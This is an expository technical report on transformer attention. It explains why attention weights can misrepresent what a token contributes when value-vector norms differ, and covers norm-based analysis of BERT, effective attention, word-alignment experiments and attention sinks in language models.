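# Value-vector norms and the gap between attention weight and information contributed

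## How an attention head builds its output

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and holds a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for each one. Its attention heads carry information between positions in the text. To update one token's vector, a head computes a new vector from each token it can draw on, then adds these vectors in proportions that sum to 1, called attention weights. These weights are easy to extract and display as heat maps, so researchers have often treated them as a record of which tokens a model uses.

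An attention head's output is a weighted sum, so it depends on the value vectors as well as the attention weights. A token can receive 80% of a head's attention and still add almost nothing to the output if its value vector is very short. A vector's length is its norm. Norms here are Euclidean (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) unless stated otherwise. Differences in these norms account for a large part of the gap between attention weight and information contributed, and the arithmetic of a single head is enough to show how the gap arises.

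### From tokens to attention weights

In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer as a translation system in which each position carried 512 numbers and each layer ran eight heads in parallel. The running vector at a position is called its residual stream. It starts from the token's stored vector, and every head and every feed-forward layer (a small network that works on one position at a time) adds its output to it. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the stream does no computing of its own. A head can therefore change a position only by adding a vector to its stream.

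Write x_j for the vector that a head reads at position j. Current models normalise the residual stream just before each block reads it, a step that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe as scaling every vector to a common length before a learned adjustment. Large differences in length at the end of the computation therefore have to come mostly from what the head does next. It multiplies x_j by learned matrices and gets three shorter vectors, each with 64 entries in the 2017 model:

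query: q_i = x_i W_Q

key: k_j = x_j W_K

value: v_j = x_j W_V + b_V

Queries and keys settle the weights. The head takes the dot product of the query at position i with the key at each position j, divides by the square root of d (the number of entries in a key), and passes the scores through a softmax:

α_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

The softmax turns the scores for position i into weights between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. Dividing by √d keeps the typical size of the scores from growing with d. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradient almost vanishes. In a model that generates text from left to right, a mask sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, which gives it a weight of zero.

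Because a head's attention weights must sum to 1, it cannot lower them all at once. When no token matches the query, the weight often goes to an attention sink, a token (commonly the first) that receives very high attention from many positions regardless of its meaning.

### Moving the output matrix inside the sum

The head now averages the value vectors by attention weight and multiplies the result by an output matrix W_O, which turns the 64 numbers back into 512 so that they fit the residual stream:

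y_i = (Σ_j α_ij v_j) W_O

Vaswani and colleagues instead concatenated the results of all eight heads and multiplied the long vector by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one block per head and show that the total is the same, so each head in effect adds its own y_i to the stream independently. Here, W_O means one head's block.

Matrix multiplication distributes over sums, so W_O can just as well go inside. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, made this rewriting the basis of their analysis:

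y_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j), where f(x) = (x W_V + b_V) W_O

The transformed value vector f(x_j) is what token j would add to the output if its attention weight were 1. Running a model this way would be very slow, but the rewriting splits the head's output into one term per token, each the token's attention weight multiplied by f(x_j).

An attention head computes the weight α_ij and the vector f(x_j) separately. The weight depends on the pair of positions and, through the softmax, on every other token in range. The vector depends on token j alone, so two positions that attend to the same token receive the same vector at different scales. In many recent models, word order enters this computation only through the weights. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) gives equations for the usual scheme, which applies a position-dependent rotation to queries and keys but not to values. Elhage and colleagues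 use the separation between weights and vectors by recording a model's attention weights on one run and holding them fixed on the next. With the weights fixed, a head's output is a linear function of its input, apart from a constant bias.

The bias b_V is the same for every token, so some of the length of f(x) may be unrelated to the token itself. Llama and several other recent model families omit this bias. Some models also add a fixed bias vector after summing the heads. Kobayashi and colleagues leave that vector out of their analysis because it carries nothing from one token to another.

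### What a reading of the weights alone assumes

Ranking tokens by α alone assumes that the transformed value vectors all have about the same length and all point in about the same direction as the output (Cunningham and Cirone, 2026, *Contribution Weights*). If both assumptions hold, the tokens' contributions differ only because of their weights, so the ranking is right.

Here is a case with three tokens and two-dimensional vectors where neither holds.

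| Token | Attention weight | Transformed value vector | Weighted vector | Weighted length | Share of summed length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | (−0.1, 0) | (−0.08, 0) | 0.08 | 14% |
| B | 0.15 | (2, 0) | (0.30, 0) | 0.30 | 52% |
| C | 0.05 | (0, 4) | (0, 0.20) | 0.20 | 34% |

Token A has 80% of the attention but only about 14% of the summed length. Token C, with a sixteenth of A's weight, adds a vector two and a half times as long as A's. The fifth column is value-weighted attention, α_ij ‖f(x_j)‖, which is exactly how far the output would move if one set the token's transformed value vector to zero and held the weights fixed.

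The summed length in this example is 0.58. The output itself is (0.22, 0.20), whose length is only about 0.30. The triangle inequality guarantees that the output can never be longer than the sum:

‖y_i‖ ≤ Σ_j α_ij ‖f(x_j)‖

The two sides are equal only when every vector with a nonzero weight points the same way. Here B and C are at right angles and A points against B, so the output is shorter than the summed length. If the weighted lengths are all tiny, the bound means the head must be adding almost nothing at that position. If they are large, the head may be adding a lot or the vectors may be cancelling each other, and we can't tell which from the lengths alone. For the same reason, A's 14% is a share of the summed length, not of the output.

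*Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) plots attention weights against value-vector lengths in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and finds that tokens with low weights can have much longer value vectors. In the paper's example, a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes a vector of length 2, twice as long as the contribution from a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1.

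A similar mismatch appears in research on the KV cache, the store of keys and values that a language model keeps for earlier tokens. The cache grows with the text, so engineers look for entries to discard. *Reformulating KV Cache Eviction Problem for Long-Context LLM Inference* (2026) tests whether attention weights alone are a good enough guide to which entries to discard. It plots the average weight and the size of the transformed value vector for a stretch of tokens in Mistral-7B. Some tokens are high on both, but others have large vectors and low weights, and the two curves often peak at different tokens. The plot covers only one stretch of tokens from one model, so it shows that the mismatch occurs but not how common it is.

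Better evidence on that point comes from Cunningham and Cirone, who sampled token pairs across all layers and heads of Llama-3.1-8B. Even among tokens with the same attention weight, the transformed value vectors varied widely in length and direction, most of all at weights below 0.2. The average cosine similarity between a transformed value vector and the output was about 0.01, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. It would need to be near 1 for the weights alone to show how much each token contributes.

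### Length before and after the output matrix

Multiplying value vectors by the output matrix W_O can change their lengths and even which of two tokens has the longer vector, because the matrix stretches some directions more than others. For example, if W_O triples the first coordinate and shrinks the second to a tenth, the value vector (1, 0) goes from length 1 to 3, while (0, 2) goes from length 2 to 0.2.

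Kobayashi and colleagues measured how unevenly f stretches vectors in BERT, a 2018 language model from Google. They computed the singular values of f, the factors by which it scales different directions, for randomly selected heads. In every head tested, the largest was at least 1.8 times the smallest. The input vectors varied in length far less than that, and the researchers attribute most of the spread in ‖f(x)‖ to f itself. Their f combines W_V with W_O, so the 1.8 figure does not isolate the effect of the output matrix.

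There are two reasons to prefer the length after W_O. First, the head adds y_i to the residual stream, so the rest of the network never receives v_j. Second, the length before W_O depends partly on an arbitrary choice of weights. Multiplying W_V and b_V by any invertible matrix M, and W_O by M⁻¹, leaves every f(x) and the model's outputs unchanged, but it can substantially change the value vectors' lengths and their ranking by length.

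Papers differ on whether to take the norm before or after W_O. Elhage and colleagues also draw value-weighted attention patterns, and cite the 2020 work for the idea, but they scale each weight by the norm of the value vector before W_O. *DropKV* (2026), a method for choosing which cache entries to discard, scores tokens by distances between vectors before W_O, although it acknowledges that the rest of the network receives the vectors after it. Its closest competitor, CriticalKV, multiplies the attention weight by a norm taken after W_O. On RULER, a benchmark for long texts, with 128,000 tokens of context and 5% of the cache kept, DropKV beat CriticalKV by 3.28 points on a Llama model, 7.34 on a Mistral model and 6.34 on a Qwen model. The two methods also differ in the norm, the use of attention weights and the selection procedure, so these margins can't be attributed to leaving out W_O,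 but they do show that a score can be useful without it. The length after W_O is still the right measure of what a head wrote to the stream, and value-weighted attention in this report always refers to that length.

### Three senses of "contributes"

A token can "contribute little" in three senses. In the three-token example, A ranks last in one sense and first in another, and the example does not determine its rank in the third.

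One meaning is size: how large a vector does the token add? Value-weighted attention answers this, and A comes last with 0.08.

Another is dependence, or how much the output would change if the token's content were different. With the weights frozen, shifting A's transformed value vector by 0.1 in any direction moves the output by 0.08. The same shift in C's vector moves it by 0.005. A comes first by this test because the derivative of Σ α f with respect to f is α. Kobayashi and colleagues criticize gradient methods, which estimate importance from such derivatives, for ignoring the vector's magnitude, as attention weights do. That criticism is fair if the goal is to measure what the token adds now, but sensitivity is a sound measure of what would happen if the token changed. The full effect is more complicated, since changing x_j also changes the token's key and hence the weights. The question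 hardly applies to some tokens, such as a fixed start-of-text marker in a left-to-right model, which can attend only to itself and so has the same vector in every text.

The last meaning is effect on the prediction. Measuring it requires an intervention, because the other heads and all the later layers may amplify a small vector or make a large one redundant before the model produces its next-token probabilities. Ferrando and colleagues describe the basic version, which is to remove a token from the input, run the model again and compare the probability it gives to the word in question. Cunningham and Cirone leave the tokens in place and set selected transformed value vectors to zero at every layer, then measure how much worse the model predicts the text. Some authors use "contribution" for both size and effect. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) defines a head's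 "contribution value" as the average length of its output before W_O, and measures its "causal contribution" separately by setting that output to zero.

"Removing a token" can mean two operations with very different results. Setting A's vector to zero while keeping its weight changes the output from (0.22, 0.20) to (0.30, 0.20). Deleting A, as cache eviction does, redistributes its 80% weight to B and C, raising their weights to 0.75 and 0.25. The output becomes (1.5, 1.0), six times as long as the original. *DropKV* gives the general rule that deleting a token with weight p and value v moves the head's average a by p/(1 − p) times (a − v). For A, p/(1 − p) is 4. A's vector is close to zero, but its large weight kept the weights of B and C small, so anyone who reports the effect of removing a token needs to specify which operation they ran.

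## Norm-based analysis and its first results in BERT and machine translation

Interest in the lengths of value vectors grew out of a puzzle about BERT. Google trained BERT to fill in hidden words, so its heads can attend to tokens on both sides of a position. Its input format adds a [CLS] token at the start of every text and a [SEP] (separator) token after each passage. In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues recorded the attention weights of BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each, on 1,000 Wikipedia segments. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of the attention went to [SEP]. Most segments had 128 tokens, two of them [SEP], so an even spread would have given [SEP] about 1.6%.

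### The no-op hypothesis

Clark and colleagues found that over 90% of the attention from a [SEP] token goes to itself and the other [SEP]. This suggests that [SEP] does not collect a summary of its passage for other heads to read, since heads building such a summary should attend broadly across the passage.

Heads with a recognisable job gave a better clue. In head 10 of layer 8, the direct object of a verb attends to that verb, and the word with the most attention is the right one 86.8% of the time. Words that aren't nouns mostly attend to [SEP] in this head. Clark and colleagues therefore proposed that attention to [SEP] is a no-op: when a head's function doesn't apply to a word, the head attends to [SEP] and adds almost nothing. (Researchers later found attention sinks with a similar role in large language models.)

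To test the idea, they computed the derivative of BERT's prediction error with respect to each attention weight. From layer 5 on, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, the derivatives for attention to [SEP] become very small. They concluded that attending more or less to [SEP] does not substantially change BERT's outputs.

The equation for a head's output shows what such a derivative contains. Write L for the prediction error and g_i for its gradient with respect to the head's output y_i. Since y_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j),

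∂L/∂α_ij = g_i · f(x_j)

The derivative is small if f(x_j) is very short, whatever g_i is. It is also small if f(x_j) is long but at right angles to g_i, in which case the head adds a large vector that does not matter for the prediction. The gradients alone could not show which case applied to [SEP].

The derivative also measures the effect of changing one attention weight while the others stay fixed, which cannot happen in a head because the softmax raises the other weights when one falls. In the earlier three-token example, token A has a very short vector and an attention weight of 0.80. Lowering that weight to 0.70 on its own moves the output by 0.01, but if B and C absorb the freed 0.10 in proportion to their existing weights, the output moves by 0.19. The small gradients are therefore good evidence that BERT's predictions depend little on what [SEP] itself adds, but much weaker evidence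 that BERT would behave the same if its heads attended to [SEP] less.

### Vector lengths in BERT

Kobayashi and colleagues studied the puzzle in 2020, using 992 Wikipedia sequences from the same data, averaging 122 tokens each. For every head in BERT-base, they compared the attention weight α with ‖f(x)‖ and with value-weighted attention. They called this method norm-based analysis.

They first checked whether the lengths vary enough to matter. Within a head, ‖f(x)‖ had an average coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.22, so typical vectors were between 0.78 and 1.22 times the head's mean length. The extremes were much further apart, ranging from 0.96 to 12.66 in the most uneven head (head 4 of layer 2) and from 1.35 to 6.15 in the most uniform one.

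The input vectors x were more alike, with an average coefficient of 0.12. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute this largely to the normalisation step at the end of each BERT layer. The spread therefore comes mainly from f. The largest singular value of f is at least 1.8 times the smallest, counting only the directions that f keeps. BERT-base stores 768 numbers per token and a value vector has 64, so each head's W_V discards at least 704 directions of its input. Two inputs of equal length can therefore produce transformed vectors of very different lengths, depending on their directions.

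Still, a spread of 22% is small compared with the differences in attention weight. Suppose the two [SEP] tokens in a 128-token text share half of a head's attention. Each then has an average weight of 25%, compared with about 0.4% for the other 126 tokens. Multiplying these weights by lengths that differ by a fifth would barely change the gap. For attention to [SEP] to act as a no-op, the [SEP] vector has to be far shorter than average in the heads that attend to it most.

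Kobayashi and colleagues totalled the attention weights for each type of token in each layer and found that [CLS], [SEP], periods and commas stood out, as Clark and colleagues had reported. The contributions of these tokens were generally small when they totalled value-weighted attention instead. They also computed Spearman rank correlations between attention weight and vector length. A correlation of +1 means that weight and length rank the tokens in the same order, and −1 means that they rank them in reverse order.

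| Type of token | Share of all weights | Correlation of α with ‖f(x)‖ |
|---|---|---|
| [SEP] | 1.6% | −0.69 |
| [CLS] | 0.8% | −0.34 |
| Periods and commas | 8.4% | −0.25 |
| All others | 89.2% | −0.06 |

The middle column gives the share of the roughly 2.2 billion individual attention weights in the calculation, not the share of total attention. Attention weight and vector length are almost unrelated for ordinary tokens, but for [SEP], larger weights tend to go with shorter vectors.

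However, the paper defines these correlations in two ways. Its main text correlates α with ‖f(x)‖, while an appendix correlates a token's average weight with its average value-weighted attention, α‖f(x)‖. Under the appendix's definition, the −0.69 would mean that [SEP] adds less in total the more attention it gets, which is a much stronger result.

The main text is almost certainly right. The paper counts 17,443,296 pairs for [CLS], which occurs once in each sequence. Dividing by the 144 heads gives 121,134, about the total number of tokens in 992 sequences of 122 tokens each. The calculation must have used one weight for each attending position, since averages per token would have given only 992 × 144 = 142,848 pairs. The correlation of −0.06 for ordinary tokens also supports the main text. Their weights vary much more than their vector lengths ‖f(x)‖, so ranking them by α and by α‖f(x)‖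 would give nearly the same order and a correlation close to 1.

The −0.69 correlation must come from differences between heads, layers and texts, because within one text and one head, a given [SEP] token's vector has the same length for every position that attends to it. A head-by-head comparison in the same paper fits this. In most heads, [SEP] has either a high average attention weight and a short vector or a low average weight and a longer one. The heads that attend to [SEP] most seem to have learned matrices that shrink its vector.

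### Frequent words

Periods, commas and the special tokens are very common in BERT's training text. Among about 30,000 word types, the period ranks second, the comma third, [SEP] 28th and [CLS] 50th. Kobayashi and colleagues suspected that BERT generally shortens the vectors of common words. They rebuilt the training data to count word frequencies, then averaged each token's attention weight and vector length over all 144 heads.

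Frequency rank (1 for the most common word) had a correlation of 0.75 with ‖f(x)‖ and only 0.06 with α. Rarer words tended to have longer transformed vectors but did not get noticeably higher attention weights. The researchers concluded that BERT reduces the contribution of frequent words by shortening their transformed vectors rather than by lowering their attention weights.

Leaving out the special tokens, periods and commas weakens the second half of that conclusion. The correlation with length falls slightly, to 0.69, but the correlation with weight rises to 0.28. Among ordinary words, rarer ones get somewhat more attention, which the heavy weights on a few very common tokens had hidden. Frequency is still much more strongly correlated with length than with weight. Common words are mostly function words such as "the" and "of", so we can't tell from these figures whether f is sensitive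 to frequency itself or to the kind of word.

Kobayashi and colleagues took all of these measurements from BERT as it ran, without deleting [SEP], changing its vector or redirecting the attention it receives to see how the predictions changed. Their results show that the heads add little from [SEP], which the gradients had left open. They don't show what BERT would lose without [SEP], because a high weight on [SEP] also keeps the weights on every other token low.

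The results also cover only the attention heads of BERT before fine-tuning. A 2021 extension includes the residual connection and normalisation. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on the model, notes that after fine-tuning, [SEP] and [CLS] both get a lot of attention, though how much depends on the task. It adds that even after correcting attention weights for vector length, most of the heads that matter most for performance do not have interpretable patterns.

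### Effective attention

A different correction to the attention weights had already removed the [SEP] peak. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) asked whether a head's attention weights can be worked out from its output alone. If T is the matrix whose rows are the transformed value vectors, one per token, and a is the list of weights at one position, then the head's output is aT. When a text has more tokens than a value vector has entries, some rows of T must be combinations of others, so there are lists of numbers n, not all zero, for which nT = 0. Adding such a list to a changes the weights without changing the output.

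These lists form the left null space of T. Its dimension is at least the number of tokens minus the number of entries in a value vector, which for 128 tokens in BERT-base is 128 − 64 = 64. Requiring the new weights to sum to 1 removes at most one dimension. The weights must also stay non-negative, but a softmax makes every weight greater than zero, so a small enough step in any remaining direction keeps them valid. Infinitely many sets of valid attention weights therefore give exactly the same output.

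*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) uses a stricter definition, which counts an alternative set of weights only if the head could have computed it from queries and keys. That can rule out many of the alternatives. It does not affect the algebra behind effective attention, which Brunner and colleagues define as what remains of a after subtracting its projection onto the null space:

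a_eff = a − proj(a), with a_eff T = aT

In the three-token example, the vectors were (−0.1, 0) for A, (2, 0) for B and (0, 4) for C. Twenty units of A cancel one unit of B, so the null space consists of all multiples of (20, 1, 0). Removing that part from the weights (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) leaves about (−0.005, 0.110, 0.050). The output is still (0.22, 0.20), but A's weight has fallen from 80% to slightly below zero.

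A loses its weight because its vector is so short that a small amount of B's vector can replace it. [SEP] can lose its weight in the same way when a text has many more tokens than a value vector has entries. On the Wikipedia data, Brunner and colleagues found that the [SEP] peak in the middle layers and the sharp punctuation peak in layers 10 to 12 both disappeared from the effective weights.

Effective attention and value-weighted attention differ when no combination of the other tokens' vectors can replace a token's vector. If C's vector were ten times as long, C would add ten times as much, but its effective weight would still be 0.050. Kobayashi and colleagues make this objection, writing that effective attention captures only whether a weight cancels. That is slightly too strong, because length does affect how effective attention divides weight among tokens that can replace each other,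 such as A and B.

Effective attention also depends on the number of tokens in the text. Without B in the example, A and C have independent vectors, so the null space contains only zero and A keeps its full weight despite adding almost nothing. In BERT-base, effective and ordinary attention are identical for texts of fewer than 64 tokens, unless the value vectors are linearly dependent, and they diverge as texts grow longer. Multiplying attention weights by vector length does not require a minimum number of tokens.

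The effective weights can also be hard to interpret. Suppose A's vector were (−2, 0), the same length as B's but in the opposite direction. The effective weights would be (0.325, −0.325, 0.050), so B's would be negative even though the head adds B's vector with a positive weight. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) criticises the method because its weights need not be positive or sum to 1, so we can't read them as shares of attention. Brunner and colleagues knew that weights could be negative and suggested that the signs might carry useful information.

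Effective attention is more convenient than a ranking by length in one respect. It is the same whether computed before or after W_O, as long as W_O does not collapse any direction of the value vectors, while a ranking by length can change.

Brunner and colleagues also examined one passage using a head in BERT's fourth layer, and saw the weights on [SEP] and [CLS] vanish. They warned against extrapolating from a single example. Sun and Marasović (2021) checked the result in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, using five tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and training BERT further on each. They used a classifier to sort attention maps by visual pattern. Vertical stripes, which mostly come from many positions attending to a special token, made up 35.5% of ordinary attention maps on a sentence-similarity task and 13.6% of effective ones. On a sentiment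 task, the share dropped only from 17.6% to 14.6%.

[SEP] and punctuation lost weight, as expected, but [CLS] did not. This contradicts the single example and differs from Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that [CLS] contributes little. Some of the disagreement may come from the models, since the norm-based results are from BERT before any task training, while Sun and Marasović link [CLS] to task training. They leave a formal comparison of the two methods to future work.

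Padding may also have affected Sun and Marasović's results. In MRPC, one of the five tasks, the model judges whether two sentences are paraphrases. Brunner and colleagues report that examples in its development set average 58 tokens. Effective and ordinary attention should be identical for most inputs that short, yet the share of vertical stripes on MRPC fell from 31.8% to 13.0%. Sun and Marasović state their condition for a null space in terms of the maximum input length, which they set to 128, so padding at the end of shorter inputs may have enlarged the null space.

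### Word alignment in a translation model

In machine translation, the scores can be compared with a right answer, which the BERT studies lacked. A translation transformer has an encoder that reads the source sentence and a decoder that writes the translation one token at a time. Some of the decoder's heads attend to the encoder's vectors for the source tokens. If such a head carries over the word being translated, its strongest connection should match human word alignment, which is a person's judgement of which source word corresponds to which target word.

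Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English translation model on European Parliament proceedings, using five random seeds. The model had six encoder layers and six decoder layers, with four attention heads per layer. They fed it reference translations and linked each English word to the German word with the highest attention weight or, in the norm-based version, the longest weighted vector. To score a layer by norm, they added a source token's weighted vectors across the four heads and took the length of the sum, so contributions from different heads could cancel.

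The human alignments cover 508 sentence pairs. As Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero (2019), in *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment*, explain, the annotators distinguished sure links from probable ones. The alignment error rate (AER) takes both into account. If A is the set of links a method proposes, S the sure links, and P the sure and probable links together, then

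AER = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|)

Suppose annotators marked four sure links and one probable link, and a method proposes five links, of which three are sure, one is probable and one is wrong. The method's AER, where lower is better, is 1 − (3 + 4)/(5 + 4), or 22%.

At each step the decoder reads one English word and predicts the next, so its attention can be matched to either word. While reading "a" and predicting "student", it might attend to the German "ein" or to "Schüler". Kobayashi and colleagues found that early layers tend to attend to the translation of the word being read, and later layers to the translation of the word being predicted. They assigned the attention at each step to the word being read in their input setting, and to the word being predicted in their output setting.

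Word alignment is easier in the input setting. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation* that in the output setting the head computes its weights before the model has chosen the next word. Two translations that first differ at that word would get the same alignment for it, even if the alternatives correspond to different source words.

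| Method | AER, input setting | AER, output setting |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, average over layers | 68.5 | 68.4 |
| Norms, average over layers | 60.4 | 62.9 |
| Weights, best layer | 29.8 | 47.7 |
| Norms, best layer | 25.0 | 41.4 |
| Norms, layer with the largest average norm | 25.0 | 83.0 |

Norms scored better than weights in every direct comparison. In the input setting, the best layer's norm-based score of 25.0 is better than the 28.4 of fast_align, a standard statistical alignment program, but worse than the 21.0 of GIZA++, an older and more accurate one (both programs' scores are from Zenkel and colleagues). SmoothGrad, a gradient-based method, scores 36.4 in the comparison by Chen and colleagues. The norm-based results also varied less between seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points against 3.7 for the weights. In a second model with eight heads per layer, the gap in the input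 setting was wider, with scores of 26.3 by norm and 38.7 by weight.

Picking the best layer requires human alignments, which a user may not have. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore also tried the layer with the largest average value-weighted attention. In the input setting, this gave the same 25.0 as picking the best layer. In the output setting, it gave 83.0, far worse than even the average layer. The result was similarly poor for the eight-head model, at 83.7.

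The researchers leave the explanation to future work, but their results suggest one. A layer's average norm does not depend on which English word we credit with the attention, so the same layer, apparently the second, must have had the largest norms in both settings. Because this layer is early, it mostly draws on the German word that matches the English word just read, and crediting its attention to the next English word puts nearly every link one place off. The layer's large norms correctly indicated that it was adding a lot from the source sentence, but not which target word the information was about.

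### How much of the gain comes from one token

Kobayashi and colleagues attribute the advantage of norms to the token that marks the end of the source sentence. Like [SEP] in BERT, it often has a high attention weight but a short transformed vector. They counted a link to this token as no link, so the weight-based method could not find the right word whenever the token had the highest weight. Multiplying the weight by the vector's length lowered the token's rank.

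If that is the main reason, simply ignoring the token should work about as well. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, tried this with the same kind of model and the same German-English test. They set the weights on the end token and the final period to zero and aligned words by the remaining weights. The AER fell to 23.5 in the input setting and 39.3 in the output setting, slightly better than the norm-based 25.0 and 41.4. So most of the gain in word alignment seems to come from discounting one or two tokens, though the norm-based method has the advantage of not requiring anyone to know in advance which tokens those are.

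That advantage is real, because the token can change from one training run to the next. Ferrando and Costa-jussà measured value vectors before W_O in five models trained with different seeds, and each model gave some common token a vector of almost zero length. In the fifth model, that token was the final period instead of the end token. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022), a tutorial, calls such tokens "throwaways".

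Attention weights can also do much better than the 29.8 in the table. Chen and colleagues trained their own German-to-English model with the same basic configuration and reached 20.9 using weights alone in the input setting. They chose the layer without human labels, by training a second model in the reverse direction and finding the two layers whose alignments agreed best. Their training settings differed, so the gap between 20.9 and 25.0 doesn't show that weights are better than norms, but it does mean that the 4.8-point gain from norms, measured on one set of models, may not carry over to others.

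A deeper problem with AER as a test of what a model uses is that it rewards agreement with human annotators, who always look for a matching source word. A model can sometimes predict the next word from the English it has already generated. After "ladies and", for example, "gentlemen" is easy to predict without the German source. An attention map that links "gentlemen" to an empty token may then describe the model accurately and still count as an error.

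Ferrando and Costa-jussà looked for this effect by adding a little random noise to the vectors of either the German words or the preceding English words and measuring how much the predicted probabilities varied. In their example sentence, the prediction of "gentlemen" depended heavily on the preceding English words. At that step, heads gave high weights to the end tokens, and the layer's attention output had a small norm. Across the test set, more than half of the attention went to the end tokens for 49.1% of prepositions and similar words, compared with 6.8% of numerals, which a model can rarely guess from the English alone.

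## Why models give high weight to tokens with small value vectors

In large language models, attention heads that aren't needed mostly attend to the first token, as such heads in BERT attend to [SEP]. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, cites a finding that this token often receives the highest weight in 98% of heads in Llama and similar models. The first token's value vectors are usually very short, a pattern called a value-state drain. Researchers have found this pattern in so many separately trained models that it probably doesn't come from one dataset or design.

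### Nowhere else to put the weight

An attention head's weights sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to copy must still add a weighted average of the value vectors available to it.

If a head has nothing relevant to add for the current word, spreading its attention evenly would still add a sizeable vector, because the value vectors don't cancel well enough. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) compared the directions of value vectors within each head. Excluding the first token, the median cosine similarity between two vectors was about 0.1 in Llama and Mistral models and 0.4 in Gemma models. For 1,000 vectors of equal length, with a cosine of 0.1 between every pair, the even average would still be about 32% as long as a single vector. With a cosine of 0.4, it would be 63% as long.

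An attention head can get its output much closer to zero by putting nearly all its weight on one token with a very short value vector. That token has to be available at every position, and in a left-to-right model only the first token is. Shortening the first token's vector also loses little information, because that token can attend only to itself and so carries nothing about the rest of the text. Shortening an ordinary word's vector would lose information that the head uses elsewhere.

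### The sink as a gate

Call the sink s and suppose that its transformed value vector f(x_s) is exactly zero. Its term drops out of the head's output, and the weights on the other tokens add up to 1 − α_is. Dividing each of those weights by their total, and multiplying by the total outside the sum, gives

y_i = (1 − α_is) Σ_{j≠s} α̂_ij f(x_j), where α̂_ij = α_ij / (1 − α_is)

The new weights α̂ sum to 1, so the weighted sum is the average the head would compute without the sink. The factor in front is between 0 and 1, so it scales this average down. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) derive this result in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* and call the factor an implicit gate.

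If A's vector in the three-token example were zero instead of short, its weight of 0.80 would shrink the average of B and C from (1.5, 1.0) to (0.30, 0.20). Raising A's weight to 0.98 would shrink the output to (0.03, 0.02), a tenth of its previous size, even though A adds nothing to the output in either case.

Value-weighted attention gives A a score of zero at both weights. This correctly measures what A adds, but it leaves out A's effect on how much B and C contribute. A high attention weight on a sink therefore indicates that the head is adding almost nothing at that position.

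The softmax formula also shows what opens the gate. Write e_j for the score of token j before the softmax, and LSE for the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the scores of all tokens except the sink. Then

1 − α_is = σ(LSE − e_s), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

LSE is at least as high as the highest score among the other tokens, and higher if several score well. The gate is more than half open when LSE exceeds the sink's score, so the sink's score acts as a threshold. In the example, raising B's score by 3 opens the gate from 0.20 to 0.79. The head then adds about (1.56, 0.05), nearly all of it from B.

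The threshold has to rise with the length of the text. If 1,000 tokens all have a score of 0, their LSE is 6.9, and holding the gate at 0.1 requires a sink score of about 9.1, even though no token matches the query.

If the sink's vector isn't quite zero, the head adds α_is f(x_s) to the gated average. As the sink's weight approaches 1, the output approaches f(x_s). *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) states as a lemma that when a head puts all its weight on the sink, the output can be exactly zero only if the sink's vector is zero. At lower weights, the other tokens' vectors could in principle cancel a nonzero sink vector, but this gets harder as the sink's weight grows, because less weight is left for the other tokens.

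### How the pattern develops in training

The gate explains why a sink with a short value vector is useful to a model, but not how training produces one. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) studied how training does this in a model small enough to analyse by hand, with one attention head and one feed-forward network.

The researchers trained the model on an artificial task called Bigram-Backcopy. Each sequence begins with a start token, followed by characters from a vocabulary of 64. Usually, the next character depends only on the current one, with probabilities estimated from Shakespeare's text. But after one of three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), the next character is a copy of the one before the trigger, so "ht" is followed by "h". The feed-forward network can learn the ordinary transitions because they depend only on the current character,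 but copying requires the attention head.

In the trained model, the head attended to the preceding character at triggers and to the start token everywhere else. The start token had the shortest transformed value vector. When Guo and colleagues set the head's output to zero, the model's predictions after triggers became worse than random guessing, while its predictions after other characters were unaffected. They call the head active at triggers and dormant elsewhere.

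The model learned both parts of the task almost perfectly within 1,000 training steps. After that, the start token's scores kept rising and its value vector kept shrinking, though there was hardly any error left to remove.

At an ordinary character, the feed-forward network already predicts correctly, and almost anything the attention head adds makes the prediction worse. Training can reduce this damage by raising the start token's score, which lowers the attention weight on the other characters, or by making the start token's value vector less harmful. These changes reinforce each other. Raising the score helps more when the start token's vector does less harm, and the pressure to make that vector less harmful grows with the start token's weight.

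Guo and colleagues prove a version of each effect for a simplified model in which the feed-forward network is already perfect and the other tokens' vectors are fixed:

- With the start token's vector held fixed at a harmless value, its score grows like ½ log t, where t is training time. Training for 100 times as long therefore multiplies the sink's odds against the other tokens by about 10.
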